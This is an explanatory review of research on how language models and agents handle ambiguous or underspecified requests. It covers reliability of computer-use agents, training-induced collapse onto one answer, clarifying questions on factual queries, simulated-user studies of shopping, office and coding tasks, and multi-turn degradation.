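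Computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, also vary from run to run. In ten attempts at each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this gap to instructions that allow several reasonable strategies, only some of which pass the automatic grader.

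To test this, they rewrote the instructions to spell out what the grader checks and ran each task three times. The share of tasks completed all three times rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5, though the last increase was too small to be statistically reliable. Feedback during the task helped more. When a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failed attempt and the agent could try again up to five times, the shares were 63.2%, 70.6% and 63.4%, respectively. When the agent was told only that it had failed before retrying, the shares were 55.7%, 66.8% and 49.6%.

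Part of the improvement probably has little to do with choosing the same reading each time. The GPT-5 agent's success rate on a single attempt also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%, as expected when an instruction reveals the grading criteria.

Randomness in word choice does not fully explain the variation. The team ran three smaller agents with that randomness switched off. Two became more reliable and one became less reliable, but all three still failed some tasks that they had completed on another run. Small changes on the screen can change the course of a long task, so two runs may differ even when the instruction has only one reading.

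### How training can fix an arbitrary winner

One possible cause of collapse is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method for problems such as mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), all the right answers in a batch receive the same credit.

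Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that this goal leaves something undecided. It depends only on the total probability of the right answers:

J = sum of p(answer) over all right answers

If a problem has three right answers, a model that always gives the first one and a model that gives each of them a third of the time both score J = 1. The goal doesn't favour either model, so which one training produces depends on how it happens to unfold.

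Suppose the three right answers start out equally likely, and the model writes a batch of eight answers, seven of them right. Seven doesn't divide by three, so one right answer must appear more often than another. Each appearance adds to an answer's probability, so the more frequent answer gains more and becomes more likely to dominate the next batch. For two right answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected change in log(p₁/p₂) at each step is

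η × A × K × (p₁ − p₂)

where η is the size of the training step, A the credit for a right answer and K the number of answers in a batch. When the probabilities are equal, the expected change is zero. Once chance puts one answer ahead, the formula predicts that its lead will grow, and that it will grow faster as the gap widens. An answer that falls to a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of batches of eight. When it doesn't appear, it gets no credit and loses more ground to the others.

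Lochab and colleagues checked this with a simple simulated model that had 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They started the three correct outputs at equal probability and trained the model five times with different random seeds. Each run ended with one output taking over, the first in three runs and the second and third in one each. When one output started with a small lead, at 41% against 32% and 27%, it won all five runs. The winner is therefore arbitrary only when the starting probabilities are nearly tied. A language model usually begins with some preference from its earlier training, and this process would strengthen it.

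As a remedy, they also added a term to the training goal that pushes the right answers toward equal probability. On real models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by an average of 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points compared with GRPO. The change in single-attempt accuracy ranged from −2.0 to +0.2 points.

This account fits ambiguous requests only when the checker accepts more than one reading. If the tests accept only one behaviour, as they do for the MBPP exercises, training favours that behaviour, so the reading the model settles on isn't arbitrary. Richter and Papadakis did not investigate what caused the collapse they measured, so the connection is plausible but untested.

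Later training can also leave a model unable to vary its answers when asked to. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model answered A in all 200 calls. Yet when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

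The team measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the target. Across five such tasks, error averaged between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight ways of requesting one sample at a time, and 0.03 for two ways of requesting a description.

Describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it because the model can state the percentages in one confident answer. Sampling correctly requires the model's next-word probabilities to match the target, and each call starts with no record of the earlier ones. On some tasks, the top answer was more than a million times as likely as the next. Bringing odds like that down to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2. Telling the model to pick a random number first and convert it into an answer doesn't help either, because that number isn't random.

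Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes this worse. In three model families, average error rose from about 0.20 before instruction tuning to between 0.34 and 0.54 after. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the error was 0.236 at the start, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after training with verifiable rewards. Most of the increase came before the last stage, so the process that Lochab and colleagues describe can explain only a small part of it.

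In these tasks, the prompt stated the target percentages, so a model could describe them by repeating them. The difference was smaller in a more realistic test with 100 opinion-survey questions and no percentages to copy. GPT-4o's estimates of how Americans had answered had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the researchers had it answer as 100 different people and added up the results. Similarly, a model may detect both readings of a program description and still write the same program every time. Richter and Papadakis note that their experiment can't distinguish this from missing the second reading.

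### Detecting ambiguity through disagreement

To see how collapse affects a tool like ClarifyGPT, Richter and Papadakis simulated its conversations with users. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 10 programs for each description. If the programs behaved differently, it also wrote a question, and a simulated user who had been told the intended behaviour answered it. This repeated until all the programs behaved alike.

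Asking questions raised the share of correct solutions on the ambiguous MBPP exercises from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% by the end, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. On HumanEval, the share rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, almost the original level. On the contradictory exercises, it rose only from 11.2% to 13.8%. Across the altered benchmarks, between 11.0% and 49.7% of tasks received a wrong program without any question.

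The researchers also report that after one question, wrong collapse on the MBPP exercises had risen to between 37.3% and 76.5%, although more tasks were being solved as well. Both can rise because a conversation ends only when the programs agree, so every unsolved task eventually counts as collapsed. The final rate on the ambiguous exercises, 48.7%, is what remains after 51.3% were solved. The tool's real weakness is that it can ask only about differences between the sampled programs. If the programs for the mixed list all counted decimals but disagreed about what to return for an empty list, the tool would ask about the empty list, and the programs would still count decimals.

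So disagreement between samples is a reason to look more closely at a request, although it may come from an ordinary mistake. Agreement is poor evidence that the request is clear. A tool that relies only on disagreement will miss the cases where the model is confidently wrong, which are also where the user has the least warning.

Asking the model directly whether a description is ambiguous has the opposite problem. When Yang and colleagues tried this on the HumanEval tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 97.0% of the descriptions that contained an ambiguous word. But about half of its flags were on clear descriptions, roughly the same share as if it had flagged everything.

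Another option is to create the disagreement on purpose. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) has a model list the points that a description leaves open, then write two programs for each point that differ only in how they settle it. The method runs both programs to find an input on which their results differ, and the user chooses the result they want. For the mixed list, the user might choose between 7.5 and 3. This can work even if the model would otherwise write the same version every time, because it is told to write both.

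Mitsui tested the method on 40 tasks, each with one decision deliberately left open. Two models found an input that distinguished the two intended programs for 92.5% of the tasks. Deciding which open points deserve the user's attention is harder. When Mitsui asked models to review descriptions for open points, they found the intended one in all 30 reviews. But they listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the intended decision.

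## Factual questions with several answers: recognising ambiguity without asking

When a model responds to an ambiguous request by writing the same program ten times, we can't tell from the programs whether it missed the other reading or noticed it and went ahead anyway. This is easier to tell with short factual questions, because researchers can have a model answer a question and separately ask it whether the question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026) did this with ten models in *Knowing but Not Showing*. Most of the models called the majority of ambiguous questions ambiguous, but almost never asked what the user meant when answering them.

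### The same questions, answered and judged

The questions came from AmbigQA, a dataset based on Google searches. Its annotators marked questions that have several answers and rewrote each one as a set of more specific questions. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random, 425 clear and 575 ambiguous. The ambiguous ones had 2,460 rewrites, or about 4.3 each.

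The study tested six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku and two sizes of Qwen2.5. None of them is current. Each model first responded to the questions, and another model, GPT-5-nano, recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate test, a prompt explained what ambiguity is and asked the model to label each question as ambiguous or not.

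The table shows six of the ten models. The last column gives the share of ambiguous questions for which the model answered every rewrite correctly.

| | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Every rewrite correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
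| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 21.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 7.1% |

GPT-4o called four in five of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only 3 of the 575. Refusals were about as rare. Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

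The second column shows that the models were poor at recognising which questions were ambiguous. Averaged over all ten, they called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it listed as one sign of ambiguity that a question "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of many questions.

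Even so, each model's behaviour differs from its judgement. GPT-4o also labelled most of the clear questions as ambiguous, but it didn't ask for clarification on any of them. Whether its label was right or wrong made almost no difference to its reply.

The answering test probably makes the models look worse than they are. Su and Cardie say the models were instructed to answer the question directly, which discourages clarifying questions. A reply that named the actress in each of the three films would also count as an answer, although it handles the ambiguity well. So the low rates show that the models rarely asked for clarification, but not that they always left out the other readings. GPT-5-nano's labels are also not fully consistent. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, with no refusals and almost no clarifying questions, yet it labelled only 91.7% as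 containing an answer and nothing else. By its own definitions, that figure should have been about 99%.

### What retrieved documents change

Assistants often search for documents before they answer, so Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages added to each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Clarifying questions, already rare, became rarer. On ambiguous questions, Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3% and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%.

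Su and Cardie conclude that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer and don't use them to look for other readings, but their data are mixed. With the passages, the average share of clear questions that the models called ambiguous fell from 49% to 38%, while the share for ambiguous questions fell only from 62% to 59%, so the models got better at telling the two apart. But they also called more of the rewrites ambiguous, 52% instead of 47%, although the rewrites specify a reading. The models may see from the passages that there are several films called *Annie*, for example, and not check whether the question already specifies one.

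### When the model knows only one answer

Asking a clarifying question might not help if the model can recall the cast of only one *Annie* film, because it has only one answer to give, whatever the user says.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) builds this objection into its definition of ambiguity. Its example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The number of valid answers is the question's "world ambiguity", which is the same for every model. The number of those answers that a particular model has learned is its "model ambiguity", which is one for a model that has learned only about the 2016 film. An earlier paper, *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024), also treated ambiguity as dependent on the model. It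 measured how much a model's uncertainty fell after the model restated a question in more specific terms.

Tang and colleagues derive a rule from their definition. A model should abstain if it knows none of the valid answers, give the answer if it knows one, and ask for clarification if it knows two or more.

The ambiguity left after this adjustment depends on the model. Larger models can produce more of the valid answers, but Tang and colleagues report that even the strongest one they tested remains "substantially below" the full number on average. Su and Cardie's results allow a rough estimate for older models. GPT-4.1 answered 55.0% of the rewrites correctly, or about 2.4 of the 4.3 readings of an average ambiguous question, while Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5%, or about 0.8 readings.

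So the objection is serious for the smallest models but can't explain GPT-4.1's behaviour. GPT-4.1 answered every rewrite correctly for 21.4% of the 575 ambiguous questions, or about 123, but asked a clarifying question about roughly two.

Errors in AmbigQA weaken these estimates somewhat. Tang and colleagues found that some of its "ambiguous" questions have only one answer as worded. For example, the rewrites of "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" add years that the user never mentioned. In other cases several rewrites have the same answer, so a model can get them all right while knowing just one fact. Tang and colleagues therefore assembled a corrected set of 100 questions. But GPT-4.1 asked only two clarifying questions, which would look reasonable only if errors affected nearly all of the 123 questions.

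To find out which answers a model gives consistently, Tang and colleagues built a method called CircleClar. The model lists all the plausible answers to a question six times. For each answer on the combined list, it writes a more specific version of the question that should have only that answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" It then answers the new question ten times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if the model gives it at least 60% of the time and more often than any other. This removes many invented answers, but not factual errors that the model repeats.

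The check helped small models most. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.5 did almost as well by listing the plausible answers once. On average, that list contained 69% of the valid answers the model knew, while 50 separate attempts to answer the question produced 58%. As with GPT-4o's random numbers in the previous section, the model could describe alternatives that it seldom produced when it had to give one answer.

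Most existing ambiguity detectors, which are designed to detect ambiguity in the question itself, did little better than chance at predicting whether a model knew more than one valid answer. The comparison included the simulated-user method of Zhang and Choi, described in the first section. Telling a model to follow the three-part rule also brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to answer, clarify or abstain. Counting the answers that CircleClar kept usually worked better.

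The rule can itself mislead users when a model recognises a reading but can't answer it. A model may know that there was a 1967 film without knowing who was in it. The rule would still have it answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the older film would get a wrong answer without warning. Naming the film in the reply would prevent that. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such readings. The measure is also better suited to a model that works from memory than to one that can search, which could ask which film the user means and then look up the cast.

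### Why raters may prefer an immediate answer

Two papers from 2024 suggest that RLHF teaches models not to ask clarifying questions, because of how developers collect human judgements. Raters usually compare only candidates for the next reply and don't see the later turns, when a clarifying question becomes useful.

Suppose ten raters compare two replies to the question about the snake. One names Scarlett Johansson and the other asks which film the user means. Seven raters have the 2016 film in mind. If they judge the replies as they stand, most of those seven will probably choose the first, because only it answers the question. Now suppose each rater can respond to the clarifying question and see what the assistant says next. If the assistant knows both films, asking leads to the right answer for all ten, while the immediate answer is right for only seven. A reward model trained on the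 first kind of judgement would give clarifying questions low scores, and RLHF would make the assistant ask them less often.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, offer this explanation as speculation. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, call it a conjecture and add a second possible cause, which is that raters are not the people who will use the assistant. A rater often can't tell what the user had in mind. Raters may also like long replies that cover every possibility more than users do, since users have to read them. (Users' own approval clicks can mislead training in other ways, which a later section covers.)

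Herlihy and colleagues first had a language model classify 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It judged that roughly a quarter lacked information essential to a good reply. GPT-4 asked questions more often when more information was missing, but direct answers remained by far its most common response.

In a second test, GPT-4 recommended films to a simulated user who had up to four requirements, some of them unstated. When the first request gave almost no information, GPT-4 met more of the requirements if it asked a few short questions before recommending anything. The replies that asked questions were the shortest on average. The direct answers to these vague requests were the longest, because GPT-4 filled them with explanations and extra titles.

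Telling GPT-4 to consider whether it had enough information hardly changed what it did, but telling it to ask about important factors the user hadn't specified did, and its recommendations improved. GPT-4 could therefore ask useful questions, but didn't do so by default. The simulated user always answered truthfully and never lost patience, so the test can't show how much questioning real people would accept.

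### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this by judging a clarifying question only after the conversation had continued. They used AmbigQA and the larger set of Google searches behind it. For each search, they simulated one user per valid answer, so the question about the snake would have two users, one expecting Holloway and the other Johansson.

The researchers began with three small models without RLHF training and trained them on clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Each model then wrote six candidate questions per search. The simulated users replied to each candidate, and a second model used each reply to give a final answer. A candidate's score was the share of users who received the answer they expected. They then trained each question-writing model to favour high-scoring candidates over low-scoring ones.

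For comparison, they trained other copies on the same candidates, but ranked by Starling, an existing reward model based on 3.8 million judgements of single replies. The table gives F1 scores for the 1,960 test questions. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
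| Always asks, questions ranked by Starling | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking clarifying questions by the final answers they led to beat Starling's ranking by 4 to 6 points. This shows that final answers are a good way to pick useful questions, but it doesn't test whether ordinary ratings discourage asking, because Starling was only used to compare questions with each other, not with an immediate answer. The two rankings also differed in more than timing, since one used the correct answers to these particular searches and the other came from a general-purpose reward model.

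The simulated users may also have been too helpful. Asking a clarifying question before answering raised Llama 2's score from 16.8 to 28.2 on ambiguous questions, but also from 25.4 to 38.3 on clear ones, which needed no clarification. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. But the simulated user saw the correct answer before replying. Although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, a reply could still give a strong hint, which a real user who didn't know the answer couldn't do.

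A useful assistant also has to decide when to ask. For the models in the last row, the researchers scored immediate answers the same way as questions and chose the immediate answer when scores tied. Llama 2's decisions matched AmbigQA's labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions with the same rate of asking. A separate model trained only to predict whether asking would help reached 59.0%. The selective Llama 2 was better at recognising when an immediate answer would be correct (61.9%, against 55.4% for random decisions), which is arguably the more useful skill.

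The case against single-turn judgements is therefore plausible but unproven. Neither paper measured how often human raters prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same conversations, one with ratings from people who saw only the next reply and the other with ratings from people who saw the whole exchange, and then count how often each copy asks. Without such a test, models may rarely ask for other reasons. For instance, the example answers that developers use in earlier training may contain few clarifying questions, and a model that imitates them would rarely ask even if raters had no bias.

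### Training since 2024

Later work has shown more clearly that training can make models ask, though it doesn't reveal whether they ever did so before or, if they did, why they stopped. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) reports that imitation was not enough. On a writing task, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.51 to 0.47 after it learned from synthetic conversations, and Qwen 2.5's fell from 0.50 to 0.46. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen 2.5's score to 0.65. A version of GPT-4o trained on real meetings and brainstorming sessions reached 0.57, so the quality of the examples may have been part of the problem.

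Rewarding only the final result also doesn't show which of several questions in a conversation helped. *SpeakRL* (2025) considers it uncertain whether such rewards can teach a model to ask meaningful questions consistently, and adds rewards for when the model asks and what it asks. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) criticises preference labels from simulated future turns for indicating only better or worse. Its method, CIGAsk, instead scores each question by how well it draws out the missing fact. An unchanging copy of a model does the scoring, so the standard stays the same as the assistant learns. A separate bonus at the end of the conversation teaches the assistant when to ask.

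After asking a good question, the assistant must still use the reply correctly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) measures asking and using the reply separately, and identifies using the reply as the remaining bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues had avoided this problem by having a separate model produce the final answer. When they merged the two models, Llama 2's score fell from 32.8 to 28.7.

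## Shopping, coding and office requests: recovering the task through conversation

One clarifying question is usually enough to find out which *Annie* film a user means. A request for "something to keep him busy" is harder because the assistant has to learn who "he" is and what he likes, and then judge when it knows enough to buy something. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on requests like this. On the vaguest requests, the models on average identified the intended task 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in office work and 32% in coding.

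### A hidden task and fifteen candidates

The five researchers, all at Stanford University, took their tasks from three existing benchmarks. Shopping-MMLU supplied products to buy, GDPval supplied office work, such as drafting a letter of intent for a property purchase, and Terminal-Bench supplied command-line coding work. Each task has a complete description, which the researchers hid from the assistant.

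A language model rewrote each description as three possible opening messages. For a toy excavator, the vaguest was "I need something to keep him busy". The middle one asked for a fun toy that would hold his attention, and the most concrete one mentioned a little kid who loves big construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys.

The simulated user has two parts, both played by language models. The part that talks to the assistant sees only what the user currently has in mind. It gives short answers, volunteers nothing, and may say that it has no preference. The other part has access to the full description. After each exchange, it updates what the user has in mind, adding only details that the conversation has plausibly brought up. For example, the user may start to picture a toy digger if the assistant asks what the boy enjoys, but an unhelpful question changes nothing. The user therefore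 works out what they want while talking, but always moves toward the same product.

The "POMDP" in the paper's title stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. Here, the assistant sees the conversation but not the task or what the user has in mind.

The assistant was instructed to ask short, specific questions, one per turn, instead of making assumptions. Once it was confident, it was to commit by ending the conversation with a special marker. It had at most 15 turns. It never bought the product or wrote the code, because the study measures only whether the assistant knew what to do.

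To measure that, the researchers put each real task in a list with 14 similar ones. For shopping, the alternatives were the top Amazon search results for the same kind of product. For the other tasks, a language model changed details such as the client's name, the size of a deposit or the number of training steps. After each turn, the model under test ranked the 15 candidates in a separate thread, so the list never entered the conversation. The main score is the share of conversations in which the model ranked the real task first at commitment.

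A random guess would be right one time in 15, or 6.7%. When the researchers had the candidates ranked from an empty conversation, the right one came first 3.2% of the time for office requests and 6.9% for coding, so the lists alone didn't reveal the answer. Fifteen equally likely candidates have an entropy of 3.9 bits, so an assistant that could see the list would need only four yes-or-no questions if each one split the remaining candidates roughly in half. The models in the study couldn't see the list and had to generate the possible differences themselves.

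### How often the models found the task

The table gives the average for the 14 models at each level of detail, and the best single result on the vaguest requests.

| | Vaguest | Middle | Most concrete | Best model on the vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% | 53.9% (Qwen3.5-35B) |
| Office work | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% | 40.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Coding | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% | 61.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

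In office work and coding, most models easily recognised the task when the first message described it well, but they had trouble getting the same details from a user who hadn't mentioned them.

Shopping stayed hard even with a concrete request. Search results for travel mugs are very similar, and the detail that distinguishes two of them may never come up in the conversation. Oddly, Qwen3.5-35B, the best model on vague requests, fell from 53.9% to 41.7% as the shopping requests became more concrete.

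A second score gives partial credit for near misses and subtracts a little for each turn:

score = 1.5 × position − 0.02 × turns

Position is 1 if the right candidate is ranked first and 0 if it is ranked last. A model that commits after five turns with the right product in third place has a position of 0.86 and a score of 1.19. On vague shopping requests, the 14 models had an average score of 0.64. They took between one and nine turns, so their average position must have been between 0.44 and 0.55. A random order would give 0.5. The models put the right product first about three times as often as chance, but when they didn't, they tended to rank it far down the list.

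A shopping result scored as a miss can still suit the user. Someone who wants to keep a child busy might be happy with any of several of the 15 toys, but the study counts only one as right. This objection to the scoring is weaker for a letter of intent, which is useless if it names the wrong client.

The newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results cover quick replies. With more reasoning, a model might identify more of what is missing.

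### When the models stopped asking

GPT-5.4 committed after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average, depending on the kind of task. The Claude and Gemini models took 3.7 to 5.9 turns, and Qwen3.5-9B took 6.4 to 8.5. The models ranked in almost the same order, from quickest to slowest, for all three kinds of task. GPT-5.4 stopped almost at once even though the models were instructed to keep asking until they were confident. In the previous section, models seldom asked questions, but there they were instructed to answer directly.

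For five models, Dai and colleagues could also read the probability of each candidate and calculate the entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. On vague shopping requests, Qwen3.5-9B's entropy fell by 0.29 over the conversation. For GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions it hardly changed, so these models were about as uncertain when they committed to a candidate as when they began.

Longer conversations didn't guarantee better answers, though. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 15.8% of the vague shopping requests, compared with 12.9% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on the other two kinds of task, was neither especially quick nor especially slow to commit to an answer. Some models ranked the right candidate lower at the end of the conversation than after the first message.

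A model's skill at a task only partly explains how well it recognises that task from a vague request. When the shopping benchmark specified everything, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88%, but their average positions on the vague requests ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. The models differed more in skill at office work and coding, where skill accounted for 43% of the variation in average position for office work and 50% for coding. The researchers attribute another 39% in each case to a separate ability to work out what the user wants. Models that were good at this in one kind of task also tended to be good at it in the others, even after the researchers removed the effect of skill.

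This evidence has two weaknesses. Eight of the 14 models come from two families, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.4, and models from the same family tend to behave alike. The skill scores for office work and coding came from a public leaderboard instead of the researchers' own runs, and any error in those scores would make the separate ability look larger than it is.

### People in the assistant's place

To compare people with the models, Dai and colleagues recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each participant held one conversation with the same simulated shopper and then ranked the 15 candidates. The study used five products: an antacid, wellington boots, a travel mug, dog treats and a toiletry bag. Participants ranked the right product first 48.0% of the time (standard error 7.1 points). On the same five products, the best model, GLM-5.1, did so 36.9% of the time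 (standard error 6.0 points), and the median model about 25%.

These conversations started from the most concrete requests, and nobody measured how people do with the vaguest ones, so the 48% should not be compared with the 22% to 32% that models scored on those.

In the fair comparison, people beat the best model by 11 points, but the combined standard error is about 9, so the gap could be due to chance. Their lead over the median model is more convincing, but it depends on which five products the researchers used. People found the antacid 66.7% of the time, and no model did better than 38.5%. But almost every model beat people on the dog treats, and GPT-5.4-mini found the toiletry bag 69.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for people.

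People scored lowest on the measure that gives partial credit, with 0.64 compared with 0.70 to 1.10 for the models. The formula implies that when people's first choice was wrong, they ranked the right product around eleventh or lower on average. Perhaps they thought carefully about their first choice and put little effort into the rest of the list.

In the most informative part of the human study, the researchers gave the participants' conversations to the 14 models and asked each model to rank the candidates. The median model was right 49.5% of the time, compared with about 25% using its own conversations, and eight models did better than the people who had asked the questions. So the models could interpret the answers about as well as people could, but they had obtained less useful information in their own conversations.

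Dai and colleagues conclude that people's advantage comes from communication. The replay doesn't show whether people asked better questions or just more of them, since people had up to 15 turns and some models stop after one or two. Cutting the human conversations to the same length as each model's would separate the two explanations.

### Training a model to find out more

The team then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping tasks. One learned from 500 example conversations, each the best of five attempts. The other learned by reinforcement, using GRPO, the method described in the section on code. Its reward depended on how high a separate, fixed model ranked the right product after reading the conversation, with a penalty for reaching 15 turns without committing to a product. The team trained both copies on concrete requests and tested them on vague ones.

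The table divides the conversations by whether the model was right and whether it was confident, meaning that its entropy at commitment was below the median.

| | Before training | After examples | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 11.0% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Right but uncertain | 4.0% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Wrong but confident | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |

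Reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 15.2% to 23.6%, but it cut confident errors by almost two thirds. Part of this fall came from the model becoming less confident overall, but its confidence also became a better guide to accuracy. The share of its confident answers that were right rose from 17% to 47%. The reward did not depend on confidence, so this improvement was a by-product of learning to hold better conversations. It matters to users at least as much as the gain in accuracy, because an assistant that can detect its own uncertainty can ask again or take a step that can be undone.

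The exact shares depend on where the median falls. In the main comparison, which included other models, the same untrained Qwen model made confident errors in only 36.3% of its shopping conversations. On the five products from the human study, the trained copies were right 22.5% and 27.5% of the time, still well below the participants' 48.0%.

### Requests that arrive in pieces or change

Users often begin with part of a request and add the rest as they go, without waiting for a question. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this with 600 instructions for coding, arithmetic, summarising and three other kinds of task. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. All 15 models did worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, by an average of 39%.

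One of the problems asks how long a boy named Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model given only the first two numbers may answer three hours. When the user then mentions the melting, the model has to drop that answer, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues found that models often filled in missing details with assumptions, answered too early, and then relied too much on those first answers.

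Rewording the instructions to split them up explains little of the drop. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the pieces together at the start and 59.1 when it received them over the course of a conversation. Repeating all of them in one last message at the end of the conversation raised the score to 76.6. That message contained all the information, so the remaining gap must come from what was said before it.

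Most of the decline came from models becoming less consistent. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. A model's best runs were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

The models in that study are now old. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) reports a broader test that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with their usual reasoning settings. Users in the test could add a detail, correct one, or switch to a related task that kept some of the earlier conditions. The researchers built each conversation backwards from a problem with a known answer, so the last message always led to the original problem.

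The table shows the share of problems GPT-5.5 solved. Each kind of change occurred twice per conversation.

| | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details added | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details corrected | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
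| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Adding details piece by piece now does little harm in arithmetic. In 2025, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on problems from the same collection, although those conversations usually had more pieces. In web research, the same kind of change still lowered GPT-5.5's score by 19 points. The samples were small, from 200 arithmetic problems down to 50 software problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Three other models solved none of the software problems when all three changes occurred. One of them, GPT-5.1, used up its allowance of tool calls, mostly on searching files.

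Switching tasks did the most harm in arithmetic and database queries, perhaps partly because a switch is ambiguous. In one conversation, a user who has been asking for a list of bank customers, limited to women born before 1950 in one district, says, "instead of listing them, I want the count." The user still means only those women but doesn't repeat the conditions. When the researchers added a reminder of the current goal and conditions to each message, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message.

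Most of the user's messages in this test came from templates, in an order fixed beforehand. The test therefore shows how well a model keeps up with changes, but not whether it could have avoided mistakes by asking.

### How simulated users differ from people

All of these studies, and several in earlier sections, replaced the user with a language model or a script. This lets researchers run thousands of conversations, but the results apply to real users only if the simulated ones behave enough like them.

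Dai and colleagues checked their simulated shopper against real people after the main study. They recruited about 25 people for each of three assistants. Each person chose something they had once bought on Amazon and tried to lead the assistant to it, and the researchers then built a simulated shopper for the same product. On average, the assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% of the time with simulated shoppers.

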